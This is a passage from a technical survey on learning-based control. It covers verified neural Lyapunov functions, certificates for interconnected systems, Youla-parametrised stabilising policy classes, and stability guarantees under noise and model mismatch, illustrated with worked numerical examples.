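The baselines are the discrete-time methods of Wu, Yang, Shi and their colleagues. The abstract of Li and colleagues' paper gives the gain in volume as 5 to 150,000 times, but it is between 2 and 4 times for three of the two-variable systems. The largest gain, for the planar quadrotor, corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each of six directions, since 7.3⁶ is about 150,000. Shi and colleagues had formally verified their own quadrotor controllers, but the much larger set was tested less rigorously, with a gradient search that found no violations. The only formal proof for it shows that trajectories cannot leave the set W ≤ 0.2, and that proof took 58 hours.

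For the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found states where W does not fall, so W is not a valid certificate on the whole set. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, which is good evidence that the controller stabilises the quadrotor.

A controller can pass a simulation test and still fail formal verification. In an experiment on the cart and pole that removed parts of the method, controllers from the first stage alone did this in every run. With the second stage added, all of them passed both. The counterexample loop without the first stage never succeeded, and neither did the two stages with random sampling.

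Li and colleagues also extended α,β-CROWN to the continuous-time condition ∇W(x)·f(x) < 0, which involves the derivatives of a network. The extended verifier was about 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the two-variable systems. dReal needed almost 11 hours for the Van der Pol oscillator.

### Structured Lyapunov functions

A suitable network architecture can guarantee that W is positive, so that only the decrease condition needs a proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several such forms. The most successful is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network,

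W(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the architecture of G ensures that the distance between any two outputs is between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. It follows that

½μ²‖x‖² ≤ W(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖²

for any weights. An input-convex network with a small added norm also guarantees positivity, but it has no such upper bound.

After verifying the training region, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify one surrounding ring after another until the verifier fails. This enlarges the certified region without retraining. The table shows the average certified area over five runs.

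| Form of W | Pendulum, initial | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, initial | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Input-convex network with absolute-value term | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The structured network more than doubles the area for the pendulum. For path tracking, a plain quadratic function does better after expansion and takes about half the total time (73 seconds against 156). The neural forms are therefore not always worth using on small problems. The pendulum is an easy case because its motor can produce about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

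Tighter bounds on G seem to help. With ν = 2μ, a single pendulum run reached an expanded area of 1,511, compared with 232 for ν = 32μ. A low ν/μ ratio keeps the sublevel sets close to round, so they fill more of a square training region, but too low a ratio may leave W too rigid to fit the system. Both test systems have only two state variables, and the controllers have 177 parameters.

### Certificates for connected systems

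Large systems often consist of many similar parts, such as vehicles driving in a line. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each part i its own Lyapunov function Wᵢ and require

Wᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Wⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ‖dᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over part i and its neighbours and dᵢ is an outside disturbance. The weights γᵢⱼ, which training also adjusts, must add up to at most 1 − ε for each part. Without disturbances, the largest of all the Wᵢ then shrinks by at least the fraction ε per step, however many parts there are.

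To see what this adds to ordinary stability, connect copies of the running example in a chain, with K = 1.5 and a coupling of strength g:

xᵢ⁺ = 0.5xᵢ + g xᵢ₋₁.

Every finite chain is stable for any g, because all eigenvalues are 0.5. But if the first state stays at 1, each later state settles at 2g times the one before it. The fiftieth state settles at about 7,600 when g = 0.6, while the effect dies out along the chain when g = 0.3. With Wᵢ = |xᵢ|, the weights add up to 0.5 + g, so g = 0.3 meets the condition and g = 0.6 does not. Engineers use the term string stability for the stronger property that disturbances do not grow along the chain. Without it, a small change of speed at the front of a line of vehicles can grow into a traffic jam further back.

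Each condition involves only one part and its neighbours, so the verifier never has to handle the whole system at once. Parts with the same dynamics, controller and connections can share one certificate. The cost then depends on how many different kinds of part there are:

| System | Parts | Verification | Training and verification | Without shared certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 41 s | 1,108 s | 1,773 s |
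| Vehicle platoon | 50 | 47 s | 1,108 s | Over 4 hours |
| Drone formation | 6 | 785 s | 1,200 s | Over 4 hours |
| Drone formation | 20 | 791 s | 1,210 s | Over 4 hours |
| Electrical microgrid | 10 | 521 s | 920 s | Over 4 hours |
| Electrical microgrid | 50 | 614 s | 1,051 s | Over 4 hours |

In a platoon test with a large, slow disturbance, the original reinforcement learning policy amplified speed errors by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. The verified controller kept the factor at 0.993. An earlier method that also combines local certificates reached 1.12.

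The theorem assumes that every part stays within its operating region. A designer who wants a region of attraction still has to find a sublevel set inside that operating region.

### How far the methods scale

The microgrid and the platoon have two or three state variables per part and 100 to 150 in total, but no single proof covers more than a few parts. For a system that does not divide this way, the practical limit is currently about eight variables. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that work from 2019 to 2024 handled systems with six to twelve state variables, but Li and colleagues write that no previous method had produced any region for their twelve-variable quadrotor.

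Results from Wei and colleagues show most clearly how verification time grows with the number of variables. With the smallest networks, proving the decrease condition took 13 seconds for the four-variable cart and pole, 8 minutes for the six-variable quadrotor and 9.5 hours for the eight-variable robot arm. The time grew about 40-fold from four to six variables and about 70-fold from six to eight. The trend is rough because the systems differ, but if it continued, a twelve-variable system would take between one and a half and five years on the same computer.

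The worst-case bound on the number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. If the verifier uses only a limit on the slope of the condition, the bound grows like (1/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the accuracy of the check. For six variables, halving δ then multiplies the bound by 64. If the verifier also uses curvature, the exponent falls to n/2 and the factor to 8.

The depth and permitted slope of W can also affect verification time. For the two-variable pendulum, dReal took 0.06 seconds to prove that a two-layer W is positive, 55 seconds for three layers and over an hour for four. Wei and colleagues' method took under a tenth of a second in all three cases. For the arm, doubling the permitted slope of W raised the time to check the decrease condition from 5.1 to 9.5 hours.

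Verification times from different papers are hard to compare, because a larger region, a smaller excluded set or a continuous-time condition makes the task harder. Common benchmarks make comparison easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for a planar quadrotor. So that more tools can attempt the problem, the benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A pass therefore proves the result only for that network, not for the quadrotor.

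### What happened to the discounted cost

The usual losses measure violations of the Lyapunov conditions and the size of the region. They don't include the stage cost ℓ or the discount factor γ, so training stops at any controller that meets the conditions. In the running example, W = x² falls by the same fraction for K = 1.5 and K = 2.5, so such a loss is the same for both. At γ = 0.1 and from x = 1, their discounted costs are 3.33 and 7.44, while the discounted cost for stabilising gains just above 1 is about 2.22.

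Some methods are indirectly linked to performance. Ledesma Martin and Pauli start from an LQR controller, although later training may move away from it. Zhou and colleagues penalise departures from the original reinforcement learning policy, which preserves much of its behaviour but does not search for the best stabilising policy. Li and colleagues train the controller to reduce the Zubov function as fast as possible. The function measures accumulated distance from the target but not control effort, so this training favours strong corrections.

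Verification does not depend on how the controller was trained, so a designer could add the discounted cost to the training loss. For low γ this would make verification harder, because the stabilising policies with the lowest discounted cost barely reduce W. In the interval example, the controller with K = 1.5 needed at least 19 boxes between 0.01 and 0.6. With K = 1.05, which has a much lower discounted cost at γ = 0.1, the same check needs at least 166.

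## Policy classes that contain only stabilising policies

A verifier checks one controller at a time, so it has to run again whenever training changes the weights. The alternative is to train within a class of policies that are all stabilising. Stable predictive controllers form such a class, but they solve an optimisation problem for every action. The Youla parametrisation, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed independently in the 1970s, avoids this optimisation. It starts from one stabilising controller and a model, and produces every other stabilising linear controller by adding a stable system driven by the model's prediction error.

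### Why the loop stays stable

In the running example, let u = −1.5x be the known controller and add an extra action v:

uₖ = −1.5xₖ + vₖ, with v = Q(e).

Q is any system that computes vₖ from the prediction errors up to step k, where

eₖ = xₖ − (2xₖ₋₁ + uₖ₋₁) and e₀ = x₀.

Suppose that the model is exact and that a disturbance wₖ enters the real system at each step. Then eₖ₊₁ = wₖ. The action changes the state and the prediction by the same amount, so it cancels, and nothing that Q does can affect its own input. The state follows

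xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + vₖ + wₖ,

which gives Σ|xₖ| ≤ 2(Σ|eₖ| + Σ|vₖ|). If Q is stable, in the sense that errors with a finite sum produce actions with a finite sum, then Σ|xₖ| is finite too and the state converges to 0.

With v = qe, the loop is stable for every q because Q receives the error and not the state. If q = 100, for example, the state rises from 1 to 100.5 in the first step and then halves at every step. If Q received the state instead, so that v = qx, the loop would be stable only for −1.5 < q < 0.5.

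The construction also works in reverse. To reproduce the policy u = −Kx, let Q be

zₖ = (2 − K)zₖ₋₁ + eₖ, vₖ = (1.5 − K)zₖ.

Here z is a copy of the state, so the total action is −Kx. This Q is stable exactly when K is stabilising, that is, when |2 − K| < 1. The discounted optimum at γ = 0.1 is K ≈ 0.27, which would need a Q whose internal state grows by 73% per step, so the class excludes it. For any other controller, we get Q by connecting that controller to a copy of the model and subtracting the known controller's action. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) states the result for linear controllers with any number of internal states.

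If sensors measure only y = Cx, an observer estimates the state:

x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + Le, e = y − Cx̂, u = −Kx̂ + Q(e).

The designer chooses L so that A − LC is stable. The estimation error x − x̂ evolves independently of u, and the same argument applies. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, also allow Q and the controllers it represents to be nonlinear.

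For a linear system, the states and actions depend linearly on Q, apart from a fixed term. A quadratic discounted cost is therefore convex in Q, and the average of two stable Qs is stable. Neither property generally holds for feedback matrices, as the earlier three-dimensional example showed.

### Neural networks as the stable part

A neural Q needs a definition of stability that suits nonlinear systems. A system is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories with the same inputs satisfy

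‖xₖᵃ − xₖᵇ‖ ≤ βαᵏ ‖x₀ᵃ − x₀ᵇ‖

for some β > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1. Each trajectory forgets its starting point exponentially fast, and this holds everywhere, including in states that training never visited. A *Lipschitz* system also limits how much its output changes when its input changes.

Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Youla-REN*, use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) for Q. A REN has linear internal dynamics connected to a layer of activation functions. The name comes from the equation for the activations s,

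s = σ(Cq + Ds + Ee + b),

where q is the internal state and C, D and E are weight matrices. Because s appears on both sides, the network has to solve for it at every step, unless D is restricted so that each unit depends only on earlier ones. The weights must satisfy an LMI for the network to be contracting. Instead of imposing this LMI during training, a smooth formula converts any vector θ of real numbers into weights that satisfy it. For a one-dimensional system q⁺ = aq + e, setting a = tanh θ does the same job, because |a| < 1 for every θ.

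Wang and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs, a large enough REN can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system as closely as desired. So for linear systems, Youla-REN can approximate every controller that makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the underlying theorem to nonlinear systems with a fully measured state, if the known controller already makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz.

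A contracting system can converge to a point other than the target. If the constant terms in Q produce v = 0.1 when the error is zero, the running example settles at x = 0.2. Wang and Manchester observed in a simulation with the effort-only cost u² that the learned policy was stable, but the state could come to rest away from the target. Removing the constant terms from Q prevents this.

With both nonlinear dynamics and partial measurements, contraction itself can fail. Barbara and colleagues give an example that, with the reference signal set to zero, is

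x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w, x̂⁺ = 0.5|x̂| + u.

The error e = x − x̂ then follows e⁺ = 0.5(|x| − |x̂|) + w. The action no longer cancels completely, because it affects later values of |x| − |x̂|. With a constant disturbance w = 2 and a Q that reacts strongly, trajectories from different starting points never merge. But they stay bounded, since |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + |w| for any Q. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this weaker guarantee, in which disturbed trajectories stay in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a radius proportional to the largest disturbance.

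A second approach comes from system level synthesis, which designs the closed loop's response to disturbances instead of the controller. For nonlinear systems, the responses must satisfy an equation that is hard to enforce together with stability. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, show that starting from a known stabilising controller K′ removes this difficulty. Every policy u = K′(x) + Q(w) has stable responses, where w is the disturbance computed from the model and Q is stable. If K′ is itself a stable map from states to actions, the class contains every policy with such responses. They also use RENs for Q, but warn that these may cover much less than the full class.

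The guarantee here is ℓp stability. If the disturbances, counting x₀ as the first, have a finite p-norm, then so do the states and actions. For p = 2 this means that Σ‖xₖ‖² is finite and the state converges to 0, whereas for p = ∞ it means only that the state stays bounded. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) notes that finite-norm disturbances do not include unending Gaussian noise. ℓp stability also allows a state that starts very close to the target to move far away before converging. For example, a Q that outputs 1 at the first step whenever x₀ ≠ 0, and 0 afterwards, is ℓp stable, but it sends the state in the running example from 0.001 to about 1. Requiring a finite limit on the ratio of output norm to input norm, called the gain, rules this out.

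Both approaches normally need a known controller that works from every starting state. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, needs only a linear feedback that stabilises the linearised system, which engineers can usually compute. The systems are in continuous time and have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The controller contains a copy x̂ of the state and an internal state q:

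x̂̇ = f(x) − s(x − x̂) + g(x)u, u = −Kx̂ + h(q, x̂, x).

Subtracting the first equation from the real dynamics gives ė = s(e) for e = x − x̂. The designer chooses s so that this error vanishes exponentially for any action. When the error is zero, the dynamics of q must also be exponentially stable near 0, and neither they nor h may depend on x.

Furieri proves that every such controller makes the target locally exponentially stable, and that every smooth controller with this property has this form. The result guarantees a region of attraction, but not its size. Of the globally stabilising controllers, the class includes only those that converge exponentially near the target, although Furieri says it includes all of them. For ẋ = u, the controller u = −x³ is globally stabilising but converges too slowly to belong to the class.

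| Policy class | System | Guarantee with an exact model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youla with linear Q | Linear | Exponential stability | Yes, for linear controllers |
| Youla-REN | Linear, or nonlinear with measured state | Contracting and Lipschitz closed loop | Yes, up to approximation error |
| Youla-REN | Nonlinear, partly measured | Trajectories stay in a tube around the undisturbed one | Contains all contracting and Lipschitz closed loops if the observer and known controller have a standard form |
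| Neural system level synthesis | Nonlinear with measured state | ℓp stability | Yes if K′ is itself stable, though RENs may cover only part |
| Linear feedback plus stable dynamics | Continuous-time, linear in the action | Local exponential stability | Yes, for smooth controllers |

### Training without a stability constraint

Because every θ gives a stabilising policy, gradient descent can minimise any differentiable cost, discounted or not, without a stability penalty or a projection step. The policy is stabilising before training and after every update, so training can stop early without losing stability. The guarantee also does not depend on the training horizon. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate trained a network to steer vehicles through a narrow valley over 100 time steps, then simulated 500 steps. The accumulated cost levelled off from all ten test starting points, with both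 the untrained and the trained network.

Random search also benefits, because every perturbed policy it tries is stabilising. Wang and colleagues suggest this could make learning on real hardware safer. Training without constraints is also faster. With 140 neurons, one round of training took 0.18 seconds, compared with 36.76 seconds for a method that projects the network back onto a set of stabilising networks after each gradient step.

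As with the predictive controllers, the guarantee applies only while θ stays fixed, so the learner should update θ between episodes.

In the running example at γ = 0.1, we can restrict Q to the form that reproduces u = −Kx and set K = 2 − tanh θ. Gradient descent then increases θ indefinitely, so K approaches 1, the limit found earlier, and the discounted cost from x = 1 approaches 2.22.

A richer Q can lower the cost further by delaying the correction. Take

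vₖ = 1.23eₖ + 2.14eₖ₋₁ + 3.71eₖ₋₂.

From x = 1, the state follows the unstable discounted optimum for three steps, reaches 5.22 and then halves at every step. The cost is 1.58, well below 2.22 and close to the unconstrained minimum of 1.53. Delaying the switch to halving brings the cost as close to 1.53 as desired, but the peak of the state grows without limit. A memoryless linear policy cannot switch in this way because its action depends only on the current state, not on how long ago a disturbance occurred. For low γ, the full Youla class therefore has no best member, and training a sufficiently flexible Q leads to ever larger excursions unless the gain of Q is limited.

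### Experiments with Youla-REN

Barbara and colleagues tested three situations in which ordinary training tends to produce unstable policies. The first was a nonlinear system with three state variables and a cost that penalised only control effort, with a heavy extra penalty above a soft limit. Applying no control minimises this cost but leaves the system unstable. Over ten random seeds, Youla-REN kept the system stable and reduced the cost well below the known controller's.

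The second was a classic linear problem with noisy measurements, in which the optimal controller can lie extremely close to instability. The baseline, called residual learning, added a REN to the same known controller but fed the REN raw measurements instead of prediction errors. Youla-REN converged smoothly to a near-optimal cost. The baseline never got near that cost, and it passed through unstable policies during training. Some of its later policies looked stable over the 100-second training horizon but diverged in longer tests.

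In the third, a linearised cart and pole had an unknown pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, but the known controller was designed for 0.2 kg. The model was wrong for most masses, so the researchers limited the Lipschitz bound of the learned part to keep the stability guarantee.

| Learned part | Input | Lipschitz bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REN with frequency filter | Prediction error | 1.7 | Stable and near-optimal for all masses |
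| Linear system with filter | Prediction error | 1.7 | Much higher cost |
| REN without filter | Prediction error | 120 | Higher cost |
| REN with filter | Raw measurement | 0.15 | Far higher cost |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | Raw measurement | None | Good for most masses, unstable for small ones |

The bounds can't be compared directly because the filters scale the signals differently. With the filters included, the REN driven by prediction errors may react about 230 times as strongly as the one driven by raw measurements. The added action has much less effect on the prediction error than on the measurement, so a larger gain is still safe. Networks trained without any known controller did worse. The LSTMs that succeeded needed many more rounds of training to reach a similar cost, and they too became unstable in long tests.

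Wang and Manchester's earlier cart-pole test shows how much the choice of network matters when all the networks receive prediction errors. The REN came within 0.55% of the cost achieved by an optimal controller that knew the pole mass, compared with 7.72% for an LSTM and 9.31% for an ordinary recurrent network.

Furieri compared a policy from the 2026 class with two residual networks, an LSTM and a feedforward network, on a simulated cart and pendulum that had to avoid two obstacles. All three had about 7,300 parameters. The new policy needed fewer training episodes than either network. The LSTM eventually reached a similar cost, but the feedforward network became unstable and failed on one of five seeds, and its cost spiked sharply on two others. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the Youla construction to fast flight.

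### The known controller and the model

The method cannot start without a stabilising controller, so it assumes part of what it is supposed to deliver. This requirement is mild for many machines, because engineers already have a controller that stabilises them but performs poorly. Otherwise, discount annealing may find one, and Furieri's construction needs only one that stabilises locally. When the class is complete, a poor starting controller does not exclude any better policy, although it can make training harder.

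Limits on the action are a more serious obstacle because they can mean that no policy can stabilise the system from every starting state, as in the running example. The global theorems then do not apply. For systems that are already stable or stabilised, *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds limits on states and actions, and *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) projects the added action onto an allowed set.

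The model is the other requirement, and an error in it can break the guarantee. Suppose that the real system is x⁺ = 2.1x + u but the controller still predicts 2x + u. Without disturbances, the prediction error after the first step is eₖ = 0.1xₖ₋₁, so Q now responds to its own earlier actions. With v = qe, the closed loop is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.6xₖ + 0.1q xₖ₋₁,

which is stable only for −10 < q < 4. The three-step Q from the discounted example fails as well, and the state grows by about 13% per step. The known controller alone would have reduced it by 40% per step.

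The remedy is to limit the gain of Q. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024), Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate prove that a small enough gain preserves stability if the model error has finite gain, and that the permitted gain grows without bound as the error shrinks to zero. *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks* (2025) proves a similar result for controllers that follow a reference signal. The limit also excludes some stabilising policies, so the class no longer contains all of them.

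A tighter Lipschitz bound does not always make a policy more robust. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, varied the bound on two simulated tasks and attacked the trained policies with disturbances designed to do the most damage. Tighter bounds worsened performance under normal conditions but often improved it under attack. But on the rotary pendulum, the tightest bound tested, 25, gave a less robust policy than some looser bounds did.

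## Noise and model error

Most of the guarantees so far assume an exact model and no persistent noise. Tube-based predictive control allows noise only if it is bounded, which rules out Gaussian noise. If noise keeps pushing the state away from the target, the state cannot converge to it, and a weaker definition of stability is needed. Model error can be less harmful than noise because it may vanish at the target.

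### What stability can mean when noise never stops

Add noise to the running example,

x⁺ = 2x + u + w,

where w has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent from step to step. Under u = −Kx, from a start at 0, the variance v of the state follows

v⁺ = (2 − K)² v + 1.

For 1 < K < 3, the variance settles at v = 1/(1 − (2 − K)²) from any start. It is 1.33 for K = 1.5 and 10.3 for K = 1.05. The lowest possible value is 1, at K = 2, because no policy can cancel noise before it arrives.

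The noise does not change the optimal discounted gain. It adds the same constant to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every action, so the value function becomes Px² + γP/(1 − γ), with the same P as before. The threshold therefore stays at γ = 1/3, but the steady-state variance rises sharply as γ approaches this value.

| γ | Optimal K | Steady variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | none, variance grows exponentially |
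| 1/3 | 1 | none, variance grows by 1 per step |
| 0.35 | 1.04 | 14.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.17 |

Three notions of stability are common for such systems:

- The closed loop is *mean-square bounded* if E‖xₖ‖² stays below some limit.
- It *converges to a steady distribution* if the probabilities of finding the state in different regions settle down.
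- A set is *recurrent* if almost every trajectory returns to it infinitely often.

In the running example, all three hold for 1 < K < 3. At K = 1 only some of them hold, because the state follows a random walk. It returns to any interval around 0 infinitely often, but its variance grows without limit and it has no steady distribution.

Noise that scales with the action separates the notions further. Suppose the only noise is in the actuator, which delivers either half or one and a half times the commanded action, with equal probability. With K = 1.1, each step multiplies the state by 1.45 or 0.35. One step of each kind halves the state, so it converges to 0 with probability 1. Yet E[x²] grows by 11% per step, because rare runs of bad luck produce enormous states. *Mean-square stability*, which means E‖xₖ‖² → 0, requires

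(2 − K)² + K²/4 < 1, that is, 1.2 < K < 2.

With this noise, the optimal gain from the Bellman equation lies inside that interval only for γ > 0.496. Actuator noise raises the threshold by about half, while additive noise does not change it. *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) covers linear systems with both kinds of noise. It gives conditions for mean-square boundedness, mean-square stability and recurrence when γ is close enough to 1, and tighter conditions for a fixed γ.

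### Supermartingale certificates

A Lyapunov function must fall at every step, which noise can prevent. The natural replacement is a function W ≥ 0 that falls in expectation,

E[W(x⁺)] ≤ W(x).

The resulting sequence W(x₀), W(x₁), … is a supermartingale, like a gambler's wealth in an unfavourable game. Two facts make it useful as a certificate. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches a level c is at most W(x₀)/c. And if W falls in expectation by at least ε at each step outside some set, the expected time to reach that set is at most W(x₀)/ε.

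The choice of W determines what we can prove. In the actuator example with K = 1.1, W = |x| falls by 10% per step on average, since (1.45 + 0.35)/2 = 0.9. This proves that x converges to 0 with probability 1, and that a trajectory from x = 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching |x| = 10. W = x² proves neither result, because it rises in expectation.

With additive noise, W cannot fall everywhere, because at the target the noise can only raise it. The usual condition therefore allows a constant b:

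E[W(x⁺)] ≤ (1 − r)W(x) + b, which gives E[W(xₖ)] ≤ (1 − r)ᵏ W(x₀) + b/r.

For W = x² in the running example, r = 1 − (2 − K)² and b = 1, so b/r is exactly the steady-state variance.

The main guarantee lost from Lyapunov's theorem is that a state starting in {x : W(x) ≤ c} stays there. Gaussian noise eventually drives the state out of any bounded set, so we can only bound the probability that it leaves within N steps. This probability is at most (W(x₀) + bN)/c. With K = 1.5, a start at 0 and W = x², the bound on reaching |x| = 20 within 100 steps is 25%. This is very loose, since 20 is about 17 steady-state standard deviations. With W = exp(x²/4), the same argument gives about 10⁻⁴². A designer who needs small failure probabilities should therefore look for certificates that grow quickly with distance.

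### Recurrence for discount factors close to 1

The deterministic bound on γ requires V⋆(x) to be at most a constant times the smallest stage cost at x. With noise, this condition fails at the target, where the stage cost can be zero but V⋆ is γP/(1 − γ). In the running example at γ = 0.99, V⋆ is about 419 at x = 0 and 423 at x = 1. Almost all of this value is the future cost of noise, which does not depend on the current state.

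Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, subtract this part. They make two main assumptions about a general nonlinear system:

- After subtracting c_γ/(1 − γ), the value function lies between a constant and an increasing function of the distance from the target. These bounds must be the same for every γ. Here c_γ is roughly the cost per step that noise makes unavoidable, and it must stay bounded as γ approaches 1.
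- The earlier detectability inequality holds in expectation, with a constant d added to allow for the "energy" that noise supplies: E[W(x⁺)] − W(x) ≤ −a(‖x‖) + ℓ(x, u) + d.

Their certificate is V⋆ + W/γ minus a constant. For the running example we can take W = 0 and d = 0. The Bellman equation then gives

E[V⋆(x⁺)] − V⋆(x) = [ (1 − γ)Px² + γP − ℓ(x, u) ] / γ.

As γ approaches 1, the first term becomes negligible on any bounded range of states. Since ℓ is at least x², V⋆ falls in expectation whenever x² exceeds a threshold slightly above P ≈ 4.24, or roughly when |x| > 2.06. The steady-state standard deviation is 1.08, so with Gaussian noise the state is within |x| ≤ 2.06 about 94% of the time.

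In general, the recurrent set contains the states with a(‖x‖) ≤ c_γ + d + δ, where δ > 0 is a margin. The theorem establishes *semiglobal practical recurrence*, with γ as the adjustable parameter. For any bounded set of starting states, any δ and any failure probability p, there are a number of steps T and a threshold γ* < 1 such that, for every γ between γ* and 1, the state enters the recurrent set within T steps with probability above 1 − p. A companion lemma gives a larger bounded region where the state stays for any chosen period with probability above 1 − p. Applying the theorem and the lemma in turn shows that the state is likely to keep returning to the recurrent set, even far into the future.

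The notion comes from Grammatico, Subbaraman and Teel, who in 2013 compared it to a robot walking on randomly rough ground. The robot is certain to fall eventually, but until then it keeps returning to particular postures. Failure is expected later when the discount factor γ is closer to 1.

The result also holds for policies that are only nearly optimal, but the recurrent set is then larger. Under extra continuity assumptions, the result still holds with small errors in the measured state, the action and the dynamics, and the permitted size of these errors does not depend on γ.

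The theorem shows that a suitable γ exists, but it is not useful for choosing one. Suppose that in the running example |x₀| ≤ 10, δ = 1 and p = 0.05. The formula in the proof gives T ≈ 34,000 steps, although without noise the state would need only two. The threshold γ* is far more conservative, because to get a bound that holds for all γ at once, the proof allows at every step for policies under which the state roughly doubles. Over 34,000 steps, this puts γ* within 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of 1, whereas the steady variance is finite for every γ above 1/3.

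### Dissipativity over probability distributions

Recurrence says that the state comes back, but not how it is distributed in between. *Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory*, by Bahari Kordabad and Gros, treats the whole probability distribution ρ of the state as the thing to stabilise. Under a fixed policy, each distribution determines the next one exactly, so the randomness disappears from the dynamics. In the running example with Gaussian noise, a normal distribution with mean m and variance v becomes one with

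m⁺ = (2 − K)m and v⁺ = (2 − K)²v + 1.

The target is now the steady distribution ρ⋆ under the optimal policy. A function D(ρ‖ρ⋆) measures how far the current distribution ρ is from ρ⋆. One choice of D is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The closed loop is D-asymptotically stable if distributions that start close to ρ⋆ stay close and D tends to zero.

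The two inequalities of strong discounted strict dissipativity carry over directly. Write L[ρ, π] for the cost of applying policy π to distribution ρ, shifted to be zero at the steady state, and σ[ρ] for the storage function, which now takes a distribution as its argument:

L[ρ, π] + σ[ρ] − γσ[ρ⁺] ≥ α(D(ρ‖ρ⋆)),

L[ρ, π] + σ[ρ] − σ[ρ⁺] − (1 − γ)V⋆[ρ⁺] ≥ α(D(ρ‖ρ⋆)).

As in the deterministic case, the first inequality makes V⋆ + σ positive away from the target and the second makes it fall.

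Bahari Kordabad and Gros stress that their theory needs more general costs than the expected stage cost, which is the obvious choice for L. If L and σ are both expected values, the left side of the first inequality is an average over states. It must be non-negative even when ρ is concentrated at a single state, and it must be zero at ρ⋆. With Gaussian noise, ρ⋆ covers every state, so under the optimal policy the left side must be zero everywhere and the inequality cannot be strict. The cost or the storage function must therefore depend nonlinearly on the distribution, for example through the square of its variance.

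The strength of the guarantee also depends on D. The definition requires D to be non-negative and to be zero when the two distributions are equal, but D may also be zero when they differ. If D compares only the means, the actuator example with K = 1.1 counts as stable because its mean shrinks by 10% per step, even though E[x²] grows without limit. A Wasserstein distance based on squared movement would reflect this growth.

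The theorem assumes bounded costs and storage functions, which excludes the expected value of x² on an unbounded state space. Checking the second inequality also requires V⋆ for distributions, which is harder to compute than V⋆ for states. Bahari Kordabad and Gros propose to learn a storage function by Q-learning, using an undiscounted planner that predicts distributions instead of states.

### Two claims on the same stability margin

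Now suppose there is no noise, but the policy is optimal for a model f while the real system is g. In their 2026 paper on plant-model mismatch, Moldenhauer and colleagues measure the error by the smallest μ with

‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ μ(‖x‖ + ‖u‖)

for all states in a given region and all allowed actions. Because this error vanishes at the target, the state can still converge to it, as noted earlier for predictive controllers.

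For quadratic costs and an infinite horizon, the real closed loop is exponentially stable if

1 − Bκ(cμ) − B(1 − γ) > 0.

Here B is the earlier bound on the undiscounted optimal value as a multiple of the state cost, c is a constant that depends on the cost matrices, B and γ, and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. With an exact model, the condition reduces to γ > 1 − 1/B. Model mismatch and discounting each contribute a term to a sum that must stay below 1, and a finite horizon adds a third. The guarantee covers initial states in the largest set {x : V⋆(x) ≤ constant} that fits inside the region where the error bound holds.

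From the formula alone, discounting seems bound to reduce the tolerance to mismatch. But κ also depends on γ. It bounds how much the value function can change when the next state differs from the predicted one. Suppose we apply the same planned actions from both states. If L is the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two states in one step, the trajectories can be Lᵏ times as far apart after k steps. The planned trajectory itself becomes cheaper over time, and discounting shrinks the later terms. Together these effects make the main contribution of step k proportional to

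[ √(γ(1 − 1/B)) · L ]ᵏ.

A lower γ reduces each of these terms after the first, but if the bracket exceeds 1, their sum still grows without limit as the horizon grows. Moldenhauer and colleagues therefore stop the comparison after a finite number of steps and use B to bound the remaining cost. Unlike earlier bounds, the resulting tolerance does not shrink to zero as the planning horizon grows.

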